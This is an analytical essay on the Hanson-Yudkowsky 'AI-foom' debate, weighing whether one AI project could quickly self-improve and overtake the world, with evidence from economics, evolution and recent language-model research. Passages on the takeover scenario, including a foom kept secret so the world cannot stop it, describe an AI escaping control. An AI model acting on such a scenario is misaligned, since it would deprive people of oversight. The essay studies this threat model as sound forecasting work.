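# Robin Hanson's "Debating Yudkowsky": his 2011 account of the AI-foom disagreement

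## The 2008 exchange, the 2011 debate and the question Hanson drew from them

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years as an artificial intelligence researcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the Singularity Institute in 2011. In 2008 they argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. They debated the question again in person in June 2011. A few days later Hanson published a short post, *Debating Yudkowsky*, on what he thought was the central point of disagreement.

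The dispute builds on an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. He pointed out that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better than they are at designing machines, so it could build a smarter successor, which could build a smarter one still. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. It could in principle run slowly, or across thousands of firms at once. "Foom" means the narrower possibility that one AI improves itself very quickly from low ability to overwhelming power.

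### The 2008 exchange

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts, most of them from November and December 2008. Hanson began the November posts with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools, and whose team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw the shape of future tools long before others did and had a skilled team for years, but the team displaced nobody, lost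 most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ones, and asked why a small team of AI minds should fare any differently.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A word processor speeds up typing, but most of the work of invention is thinking. A small team also gets nearly all its progress from outside. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% boost to its own productivity raises the total by only 0.5%. An AI that rewrites its own thinking would bring the main part of the work inside the loop. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. Under a constant outside push *m*, ability grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the rate of growth is proportional to the ability already reached, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and ability grows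 exponentially, as *e*^(*mt*). He expected a chain of several such processes either to peter out or to run away, with little room in between. Hanson was unpersuaded because dozens of factors speed one another up in real economies, and the total still usually grows at a steady exponential rate. Haggstrom (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing overall but was not sure he had fully met the Engelbart challenge, because once an AI's thinking is fast, something other than thinking may become the bottleneck, and its loop could peter out too.

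Kaj Sotala, who wrote a summary for the book, reports that Hanson gave less than a 1% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 10%, to a single hand-coded AI (one that programmers write directly rather than by copying a brain) going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Both figures come from a post Hanson wrote on 18 November 2008, and the second is only his reading of what Yudkowsky "seems" to think. In the same post, Hanson said they agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. He attributed the gap between the two estimates to the concepts each man relied on. Hanson took his from the study of economic growth, where researchers had already tested them on real cases, and he would call them vetted abstractions, while Yudkowsky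 had developed his own.

### The motion

The debate took place on Wednesday 29 June 2011 at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. It lasted about ninety minutes, and the audience voted before and after. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates it to "Wednesday June 30", but the 30th was a Thursday. Hanson published his post on 3 July.

Yudkowsky spoke for the motion and Hanson against it. As Hanson's post words the motion, the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. A first mover is the person, team or region that has a new capability before others. On the night, Yudkowsky had forgotten the exact wording, and Hanson recalled it without the word "much". Leaving out that word makes the motion a little easier to defend.

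The comparison with farming and industry comes from Hanson's work on long-run growth. In his June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*, he identified perhaps four jumps to a faster growth rate, which came with the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum the same year, he added that the transitions to farming and industry each took much less time than the previous economy had needed to double.

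The motion depends on who got the gains. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, because other species could neither copy them nor trade with them. Hanson told the audience that with farming the split was more like fifty-fifty. The first farmers spread out and took territory, while other locals copied and interbred with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early to industry but did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, though its regions needed one another and a large economy around them, and outsiders could copy what they did. Hanson attributes the narrowing of these leads mainly to leakage, meaning that a team's discoveries spread to its rivals whether or not the team intends it.

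If the first farmers ended up with about half, a "much larger fraction" has to mean most of the world, which is a high standard to meet. But the motion omits the rise of humans, which Yudkowsky thinks is the closest precedent. He asked the audience whether the next big thing would look more like the rise of human intelligence or more like the Industrial Revolution, and much of the debate was about that question. Three or four events are also a weak basis for any forecast, as the statistician Haggstrom objects.

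### The scenario, step by step

In the post, Hanson reduces the dispute to one question: "how chunky and powerful" are the undiscovered insights into thinking in general? A chunky insight is a discovery that gives a large gain in one step. (A later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, uses the word "lumpy" instead.) These insights concern architecture, the general design of a mind, rather than content, the many particular facts, skills and routines it holds.

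He then builds the foom scenario in the form he thinks it would need to take:

1. Many powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered, and a mind has to be rebuilt to use any of them. Ordinary humans can't.
2. AI research reaches a pivotal level, and at that point one team finds such an insight and builds an AI around it.
3. This AI searches for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams put together, even though those teams share their results.
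4. It finds another insight, restructures itself to use it, and repeats the process until it is fantastically good at thinking in general. (A single insight might be strong enough to get it there in one jump.)
5. It can now outcompete the whole world at learning particular things. It started out knowing almost nothing, and within a few weeks it knows more than everyone else combined.

The condition that humans can't use the insights matters because otherwise rival researchers would read about the discovery, think better themselves and close the gap. In the third step, the AI has to beat the pooled efforts of its rivals, which is much harder than beating the second-best team. In the last step, the AI goes from having a better design to having knowledge of the world, and Hanson doubts that design alone could give it that knowledge.

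In 2008 Hanson tried to estimate how much improvement this would take. Twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness multiply it by 2^20, or about a million, and he thought that "nowhere near enough". Three days later he guessed that the AI would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, because the world holds about 10^10 humans and the AI would start far below the level of one. That is some 66 doublings (Hanson says sixty), supposedly in about a week. Yudkowsky did not accept that he had claimed this. He expected that an AI would take some years of work to reach a critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could build nanotechnology, and grow further after that. His argument would also still hold if the foom took two years instead of a week. Hanson replied that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year in which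 to destroy it, and Yudkowsky answered that people have kept secrets for two years before. The "few weeks" in Hanson's post is therefore shorter than the longest foom Yudkowsky was prepared to defend.

Hanson also excludes two advantages of AI over brains, the speed of silicon and a program's ability to edit its own code. Yudkowsky cited both in the debate. He said that his laptop ran at about two billion cycles a second and a brain at about two hundred, and that a mind running even a million times faster than ours would live through a subjective year in 31 seconds. Hanson replied that lots of people have those machines in their basements. Every AI team gets the same benefits from silicon, so it can't explain why one team would leave the rest behind.

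This argument about rival teams seems right if the rivals also have working AIs. Yudkowsky pictured a period when they do not. One project crosses the threshold first, and for a while everyone else still does AI research with human brains, which nobody can speed up or edit. During that period only one team benefits in practice from the speed of silicon, even though every team owns the chips. How much the exclusion settles therefore depends on how long the period lasts and whether there is a sharp threshold at all.

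### Possible, fast or local

In the debate, the speakers often mixed up three questions: whether machines far smarter than people are possible, how fast they will arrive, and whether the growth will be local. Growth is local when one project grows faster than the rest of the world, and global when many projects share the growth by trading and copying.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that someone with sufficiently advanced technology could take over the world. An audience member asked whether someone could do so with a room-sized object brought back from a thousand years in the future. "I have no doubt of that," Hanson said. Yudkowsky held up a mobile phone and asked whether an object of that size would be enough, and Hanson answered, "Probably."

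Hanson told the audience that machines would quite likely make the economy grow much faster. In 2008 he had suggested that it might double every week to a month after the next transition, compared with a current doubling time that Yudkowsky put at sixteen years. That growth would be explosive by ordinary standards, but Hanson was describing a whole economy speeding up together. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about "how local that rate of change might start".

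Yudkowsky complained during the debate that Hanson was equivocating, sometimes arguing that nobody could cross the gap between human and far greater intelligence and sometimes that many people would cross it together. Hanson granted that a box the size of a brain could be vastly more powerful than a brain, but he denied that one magic innovation would get anybody there. Yudkowsky's complaint is understandable, since that denial can sound like doubt about superintelligence itself.

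Another questioner asked whether a local takeover becomes more likely if machines go from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability in a short time. Hanson said it depends on how fast everything else is moving. A year is a long time in a world economy that doubles every month. And if improvements of 1% appear every day and everyone shares them, they compound to a factor of about 38 over a year without putting anyone ahead. But both men agreed that a faster jump makes a local outcome more likely if all the other speeds are held constant.

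Hanson himself raised one case, whole-brain emulation, in which he shared more of Yudkowsky's worry. Emulation means scanning a particular brain and building a computer model that works as the brain does. He thinks this is the most likely way for the content of human heads to get into machines. It has a sharp threshold, because an emulation that is almost right doesn't work, while one that is right works as well as the person scanned. If computing is already cheap when the first emulation works, the team that built it can run a great many copies at high speed before anyone else has one.

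How dangerous this is depends on which of the necessary technologies arrives last. If computing power is last, the first emulations are expensive to run and the leading team gains no huge economic power. If scanning is last, Hanson expected a big consortium to form and pay for the final scan. If modelling, the step that turns a scan into working simulated cells, is last, the result is disruptive because nobody can predict when that work will be done. He thought it relatively unlikely that computing would already be cheap by then. Still, he had conceded less in 2008, when he could not see how a leading project would get much more than a year ahead or could take over the world. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to that exchange, objected that a team could copy a few loyal experts into millions of workers with the same aims. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

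Yudkowsky extended the exception to minds. He said that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he thought that getting 90% of a human right likewise gives you something like a chimpanzee, which cannot do science at all. Hanson accepted the threshold for emulations but was more sceptical that any such step in architecture separates humans from chimps. He thought the difference had more to do with humans having managed to live and work together.

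## Yudkowsky's six reasons to expect large insights, and Hanson's replies

Yudkowsky's phone-number comparison draws on his wider view that a brain contains surprisingly little design. In the debate, which he and Hanson reprint in their book, he based his argument for this view on the size of the genome and the speed of evolution.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would need a thousand deep mathematical insights to build a mind, because he thought the brain was a simpler artifact than Windows Vista, though it uses its complexity much better. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of DNA. He took at least 90% of it to be junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes, and the roughly thirty thousand genes have to specify the whole body as well as the brain.

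This argument applies only to the brain's inborn design. An adult brain also holds decades of learning, which is part of what Hanson means by content, and the size of the genome doesn't limit that. A small genome could also hold many insights, since a thousand insights of ten kilobytes each would take up only ten megabytes.

Yudkowsky's tighter argument is that selection works too slowly to have added much new design to humans since their line split from that of chimpanzees. If two parents have sixteen children and the population stays level, only two of the sixteen can reproduce, and picking one in eight (2^3) supplies three bits of selection. Yudkowsky cited a bound on the order of one bit per generation, and mentioned another argument that allows more. The two lines split about five million years ago, which is 250,000 generations of twenty years each. At one bit per generation, selection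 could have added only about 31 kilobytes of new design. The two species have almost the same brain areas, though some are larger in humans, and Yudkowsky called human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake".

Yudkowsky's estimate of how many insights were still missing was more of a guess, and he presented it as one. He took Judea Pearl's work on causality as an example of a single insight, compared what cognitive science already understands with what it doesn't, and estimated that about ten more of that size remained. Later, when Hanson said that foom would need many powerful architectural insights, Yudkowsky replied that "you just need one or two". The two figures are compatible if it takes ten insights to build a working mind and one or two for that mind to surpass the others.

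Hanson found it hard to believe that one insight could let a box with almost no knowledge outcompete the world. He compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a city in the desert with better roads and subways, but few people would move there, because a city is good when lots of people do lots of specific things in it. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a function. These comparisons clarify the two positions but aren't evidence for either.

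In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting powerful undiscovered insights, and answers each one. Hanson chose the reasons, and the genome argument isn't among them.

### The IQ factor

The first reason is that human mental abilities have a strong common factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904. To measure this, researchers give many people a set of tests, correlate every pair of tests, and find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. That sum is the general factor, or *g*. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

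If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the factor's share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. For ten tests with correlations of 0.4, the share is 46%. Because the share depends only on the correlations, we can't infer from it what caused the correlations.

Hanson suggests three causes that require no special design. One is assortative mating. If people good with words tend to have children with people good with numbers, the children will often inherit both strengths, and the two abilities will correlate across the population even if they use separate genes and parts of the brain. Abilities may also complement each other, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics from books. Finally, people may differ in some chemical resource that the whole brain uses, so that one person does better at everything than another whose brain has the same layout. Krakauer lists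 several similar explanations proposed by psychologists, including the idea that different tests draw on overlapping mental processes, and distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a single thing in the head.

Yudkowsky isn't well placed to object, because his own account of evolution leads to the same conclusion. A sexually reproducing species can't have a complex mechanism in only half its members. If the mechanism needs ten genes, each with a frequency of 50%, only about 0.1% of people have all ten. He inferred that everyone without specific damage has the same mental machinery. If so, high-IQ people have no mechanism that low-IQ people lack, which is what Hanson says. In his closing remarks Yudkowsky called *g* "pretty weak evidence".

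His point about the size of the effect was better. He said that a 30-point IQ gap reflects a tiny difference between brains, yet seems to make a large difference to what people can do. If something as simple as a resource level causes this, an engineer might be able to raise that level far beyond the human range, but rival teams could raise it too.

### The same factor in AI models

Language models allow a check that nobody could make in 2011. Almost all of them use the Transformer, a general neural network architecture from 2017. If a strong common factor meant that some minds had a major architectural feature that others lacked, the factor should be weak among these models.

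Scores on different benchmarks are very strongly correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, took scores from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 for the 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks, which ranged from science questions to professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The formula above predicts that the first component would account for about 81% of the variation, and it accounted for 79.4%. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, one factor accounts for 75%. The pattern also holds across academic subjects. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), many subjects in fields such as history, medicine and law have rank correlations above 0.98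 with a general trait, although a smaller group departs from it substantially.

Model size is part of the explanation. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) tended to score higher on it. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

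Kearns concludes that the general factor is a proxy for size, but the data don't fully support this. Size explained a little under half of the variation in the factor, and a correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. Kearns also found that the dominant factor split into pieces of 41%, 36% and 14% in a statistical model that rescaled the scores and included size. But the split seems to come from the rescaling, because a version with the same rescaling but without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%.

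Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range for that drop includes zero. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) also identifies size and release date as the main influences on benchmark scores.

All this supports Hanson's first reply. A general factor can be strong among minds with the same broad architecture, and some of it correlates with a resource that builders can buy more of. Release date is harder to interpret because newer models also have better data and training methods, and some of those changes may be architectural.

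Any such study also can't measure the value of something all the models have in common, because factor analysis works on differences. Even if the Transformer were the most important insight in the history of AI, it would explain none of the variation among Transformers. Similarly, IQ tests given only to humans can't detect whatever all humans have and chimpanzees lack.

Krakauer comes closer to testing a change in method by tracking the factor over time. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, when laboratories were mostly scaling up the same recipe. It accounted for 64% among four models from after September 2024, when some systems had begun to reason at length before answering. The new method could have caused this drop if it helped more with hard mathematics and science than with recall, which would mean that a real advance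 doesn't have to improve every ability together. But four models are far too few to establish this, and Krakauer's significance tests did not confirm a second factor. Some specialisation does exist. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that a single capability number predicts most scores well, but they cite an analysis with a second component, which separates models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics from the rest.

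### Errors in human reasoning

Yudkowsky's second reason was that people make many specific mistakes in reasoning. His example was the Wason selection task. Each card has a number on one side and a letter on the other, and the player has to test the rule that every even number is paired with a vowel. The player should turn over the even number and the consonant, because only an even number paired with a consonant breaks the rule. Many people turn over the vowel, which can't break it. Yudkowsky said psychologists had found a hundred such failures, and he called the brain a "completely crap design".

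Hanson replies that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost, and that it isn't clear people suffer much from these biases in real choices. Cheaper computing will make future minds more reliable, but he doesn't count that as a new architectural insight.

The trade-off isn't a very convincing explanation of the card problem because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, there are only a few cards and the brain has billions of neurons to work on them. Still, a person who learns why the consonant matters can then solve the puzzle with the same brain, so they may have been missing a piece of content. The errors are good evidence that better reasoning than ours is possible, which Hanson never denied. But they provide little evidence about whether the improvement would come from a few large discoveries or from thousands of small corrections.

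### Chimpanzees and culture

The third reason is that humans have completely dominated chimpanzees. This is the most important of the six because it's a real case of one kind of mind far surpassing a very similar kind. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have content of their own, such as knowing how to draw an ant-covered branch out of an anthill, a skill most humans lack. But their different experience gives them no advantage in any field of science. He concluded that a mind with slightly less architecture can't compete at all, whatever it has learned.

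Hanson attributes the difference to culture. Chimpanzees pass on some skills, but not enough. Language let humans pass on more skills, and do so more precisely, while free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for what they learned. He adds that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and much larger ones after that.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each generation makes new discoveries equal to 5% of what the last one knew. If it retains 94% of the old knowledge, the total shrinks by 1% per generation. If it retains 96%, the total grows by 1% per generation, and after a thousand generations it is about 21,000 times larger. A slight improvement in memory or speech could make that difference, without any new principle of thinking.

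Hanson's explanation of human success doesn't require a large design change, and Yudkowsky thinks there wasn't time for one. Yudkowsky thinks a small change made humans much better thinkers, while Hanson thinks it let them accumulate what others had learned.

But if a slight improvement took one lineage over the threshold, as in Hanson's version, it also gave one group control of the planet while its nearest relatives got almost nothing. The motion predicted that kind of outcome for AI. The threshold idea counters the claim that there must be chunky insights, but it also suggests that a first mover might not need a chunky insight.

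Hanson's best defence is that chimpanzees, unlike the second movers in farming and industry, could neither copy the leaders nor complement them. They couldn't learn language by listening to their human neighbours, and they had little to trade. Rival AI teams can read one another's papers and buy one another's products, so in this respect they are more like early farmers than like chimpanzees.

A commenter under the post imagined the same debate within a tribe of *Homo erectus*. One member argues that a single tribe could evolve new mental abilities and conquer all the others. Another, "Hanson erectus", thinks this unlikely and expects *erectus* everywhere to turn into Cro-Magnons at once. The commenter allowed that AI development in a globalised economy might be different. This is a good objection because the rival tribes are about as similar to one another as rival AI teams are. But a tribe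 can't copy a useful gene by watching its neighbours, and interbreeding takes generations. Similarity between rivals evidently isn't enough to prevent a takeover, because it also matters how quickly the advantage can spread.

Hanson also defended his position by asking how many more steps like this there are, since culture may have been a one-off. He said that if a group of people had somewhat better brains but lived isolated in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them, because we have a vast base of accumulated culture and they would have to start again. Krakauer partly supports this view of where human power comes from. He attributes the gains of the last 50,000 years to tools such as writing, mathematical notation and institutions, and says they came after the brain had stopped changing substantially. That fits Hanson's account of what humans did with culture, but it doesn't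 explain why they could start accumulating it when chimpanzees couldn't.

The forest example is less reassuring for AI. Yudkowsky expected an AI to download much of what it needed from the internet, which would give it our base of culture without the centuries of work it took to build. Much then depends on how far reading can replace practical experience, which the chimpanzee case doesn't show.

### Chimpanzees as scientists

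The fourth reason is that chimpanzees can't work as scientists even when humans raise them. Yudkowsky cited Kanzi, who picked up some human communication as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother. (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee, but Kanzi was a bonobo, a closely related species.) Kanzi's abilities were remarkable, but he did not become a scientist. This directly challenges the cultural explanation, because Kanzi grew up in human culture and could absorb only a little of it.

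The first of Hanson's two answers is domestication. Humans have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species, and most animals won't take orders even when they are clever enough to understand them. He told the audience that a chimpanzee might do a task for a couple of hours, then go crazy and smash everything some time in the next week. With a better temperament, it could fill many roles, even in a laboratory. Yudkowsky asked whether it could be an innovator, and Hanson did not say that it could.

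Domestication is a reasonable explanation for why chimpanzees don't do simple jobs. It doesn't explain why they don't make discoveries, which was the question.

Hanson's second answer is stronger. People with low IQs can't function at the top levels of human society either, and there is no reason to think they lack a special architecture, so an inability to do science is weak evidence of a missing mechanism. But the comparison is limited, because most people with low IQs still learn to speak in full sentences and absorb much of their culture, which Kanzi did not come close to doing. Something in the human brain makes culture much easier to absorb, even if the difference is only one of degree.

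Yudkowsky thought that brain size might be part of the explanation. He said that a human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't compete with one human. He took this to mean that enlarging a single mind achieves far more than having several minds talk to each other. The comparison isn't clean, since the human has a culture and the chimpanzees don't. And if size is what matters, this argues for more computing power, which Hanson regards as available to every team.

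### The invention of science

The fifth reason is that science, once invented, produced progress in many different fields. Yudkowsky called it a "core trick". Chemists and biologists developed their own specialised skills, but they shared the experimental method. He thought learning in general might also have a core trick, something like Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. He acknowledged that nobody can compute the full version, so a real mind would have to approximate it.

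Hanson replies that science couldn't work until it had a large enough community whose members communicated enough. He says people had probably tried similar things many times on too small a scale, and that human brains hadn't changed when science did succeed.

Hanson names no earlier attempts in the post, so that part of his reply is conjecture. His last point matters most. Ordinary humans can't use the insights in the foom scenario without rebuilding their brains, whereas they learn science at school. Yudkowsky's example shows that a general method can help in many subjects at once, which counts against the idea that all useful knowledge is local detail. But science spread by teaching and publication, so it's a poor precedent for an advantage that stays inside one mind.

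### What AGI researchers work on

Yudkowsky's last reason was about projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle mental tasks in general. He said that these projects tended to write their own code and use little of one another's cognitive content. He compared them to species, whose members share genes with each other but not with other species.

Hanson answers that AGI researchers were a small community, and that the vast majority of AI researchers worked on collecting and implementing small insights. He adds that a researcher might work on architecture because it leads to papers, whether or not it leads to powerful AI. Integrating a lot of content takes a large team, and a small local change to a large project is hard to publish.

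This seems a sufficient reply to the argument from what researchers do. The description is also out of date. Today's leading language models share the Transformer architecture, and Krakauer notes that their builders train them on overlapping collections of internet text. Neither man described this much sharing of architecture and content in 2011.

The Transformer offers some support for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Kearns attributes its success to the ability to train it on many processors in parallel and to the enormous amount of text on the internet. In his data, the computing power used for training grew tenfold about every five years before 2017 and about every 1.2 years afterwards. If the design caused even part of that change, one architectural insight had a large effect, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the design worked by making more computing power and more content useful, and rival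 teams could use it too because its inventors published it.

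## Hanson's five reasons to expect many small insights, and whether one team can pull ahead

Even if all of Hanson's replies succeed, they only remove Yudkowsky's evidence for large undiscovered insights. Hanson also needed evidence that such insights are rare, and in *Debating Yudkowsky* he gives five reasons to think they are. Those reasons are easier to judge now than in 2011 because AI has changed so much since then.

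### Small innovations and faster growth

Hanson begins with research on economic and technical innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Innovations that help with a wide range of tasks are rarer and usually need many smaller ones to support them. "Intelligence" covers nearly every mental task, so an insight that improved all of it would be about as broad as an innovation can be. Innovations also come from many users and builders, as he had argued from Engelbart's case. In the debate, Hanson said that a programming language with many users tends to improve faster than one with few, so an AI working alone in a basement would need some other huge advantage to make up for its isolation.

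Yudkowsky also expected small gains, but only after some very large insights and an AI's first rounds of self-improvement. He gave farming as an example: people first had the idea of growing plants, then learned to grow particular crops. The innovation research doesn't rule out such large insights, because small improvements can supply most of the total value even if a large one occasionally turns up. Yudkowsky thought foom needed only one or two large insights, so Hanson's point about breadth is more relevant because it concerns how rare they are.

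His next reason comes from the history of growth. He says that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but made their capacity to do so grow faster, and that the same was true of farming and industry. He thinks the key in all three cases was a better way to spread innovations, so any improvement in the human brain must have worked mainly by helping people share what they knew.

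This fits Hanson's view that culture explains the human lead over chimpanzees. But Yudkowsky also predicts a higher growth rate, and a team that grows faster than all the others will pull ahead even if they all start at the same level. The history supports Hanson only if other teams can share in the faster growth. In a 2013 post reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson called these three events a "useful, if weak" guide, which seems about right.

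### New names for old ideas

Hanson's third reason is that older AI researchers told him they had seen many new architectures, nearly all of which rearranged earlier ones. He said in the debate that the field kept cycling through a similar set of concepts under new names.

The Transformer partly bears this out. Researchers had already added its central mechanism, attention, to older translation networks, and "Attention Is All You Need" introduced a network built around it. A veteran could reasonably have called that a rearrangement of existing ideas, but it had a very large effect.

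Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked whether the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from a few large changes or many small ones. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and compared how much computing power each version needed to reach the same performance. Then they extrapolated to the much larger training runs of 2023:

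| Change | Estimated saving in computing power |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times |

Together these changes give a saving of about 3,360 times. Because the savings multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which gives the Transformer 72% of the total (log 352 / log 3,360). Most of the other changes saved less than a factor of two each.

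This is the best evidence against Hanson's view that large architectural insights are rare, though it rests on a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the Transformer's gain lower, at 10 to 50 times at large scale. An earlier estimate put the total saving at 22,000 times, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest the missing factor of 6.5 could include better data or a long tail of small innovations.

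Their results are also awkward for Yudkowsky. In the debate he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team combines its own deep insights with published ones. But the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one and 77 times at the computing budgets of 2017. A team with little computing power would have seen only a modest gain and might not have realised how important the Transformer was.

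### Eurisko and Cyc

Hanson's fourth reason is a lesson that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat drew from his own work. In the 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, a program that used rules of thumb to solve problems and could modify those rules. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Eurisko's improvement slowed and then stopped, and Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. He thought that the more knowledge a system has, the faster it can learn.

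Lenat therefore started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system had enough knowledge to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson agrees with Lenat's diagnosis. If a good architecture for self-improvement stalls because it lacks content, a better architecture won't take an AI from almost no knowledge to outcompeting the world.

Yudkowsky replied that Cyc counted against this. Lenat's team had put in lots of knowledge and Cyc was supposed to take off, but "it totally didn't". Hanson answered that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough. Yudkowsky granted that the theory could technically still be right, but thought it looked worse with every year that Cyc failed to take off.

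In 2008 he had made a deeper objection, that Cyc didn't contain real knowledge. If someone replaced all its English names with random symbols, he said, nearly all its apparent knowledge of the world would disappear, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Hanson pointed out that people couldn't hold a conversation either if all their words were replaced this way. That's fair about conversation, but people could still find their way home without words, whereas Cyc could only draw conclusions and ask questions.

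Hanson also predicted in that exchange that if knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge, because no other source came close to its size and integration. Language model developers instead used internet text, and a general learning procedure extracted the knowledge from it. Lenat was right that a capable system needs a huge amount of content, and so was Yudkowsky in arguing that a system should be able to produce its own knowledge, which he thought much better than having people tell it one fact at a time.

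Language models also complicate the two men's analogies for a mind, which were a city for Hanson and a car for Yudkowsky. In a 2010 post Hanson imagined someone discovering a deep theory of cities, using it to design a city worth trillions, and spending the profits on a war machine. He said nobody worries about this because nobody expects a flash of insight to produce such a theory. In the debate Yudkowsky said a car goes forward because of its design, and asked what its "mysterious forwardness" was supposed to be. Engineers can describe a language model's general design fairly briefly, as they can a car's, but the model also contains a vast store of detail that nobody fully understands, as a city does.

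Since the Transformer arrived, the detail may have mattered more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 with the improvement in public training data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made the larger difference, although they call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that most recent software progress comes from data quality. This supports Hanson, but GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison leaves out the largest architectural gain.

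### Cheaper hardware

Hanson's last reason is that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. The big successes of the time, he says, also came from integrating many small contributions. His examples were Watson, the IBM system that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig's argument that masses of data beat elegant theories of language. He wrote that new architecture "deserves only small credit".

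Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, largely agree with Hanson about the period from late 2022 to early 2025. They analysed 809 language models and attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. The computing power behind the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across the field were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computing power.

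By contrast, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. Mertens and colleagues relied on such estimates for some closed models, though their main result held when they left those models out. They also excluded models that reason at length before answering. Kaplan's account covers later models and uses the company's own figures, so it's better evidence about recent years, and it counts against Hanson's fifth reason.

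In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimate that the training computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. One brilliant idea a year could produce that rate, but so could 180 improvements of 1% each, since 1.01^180 is about 6. We therefore can't infer from the rate alone that Yudkowsky was right about large insights, or tell who gets to use the improvements.

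### Why the size of an insight matters

Suppose two AI teams are equally good, and one finds ten improvements of 1% that the other lacks. Together, these put it about 10% ahead (1.01^10 ≈ 1.10). If it instead finds one improvement that doubles performance and keeps it private, it is 100% ahead. Small insights also tend to cancel out. Hanson said in the debate that a team might have thirty insights its rivals lack, while the rivals have thirty of their own. A large lead is more likely when only one insight matters and one team has it.

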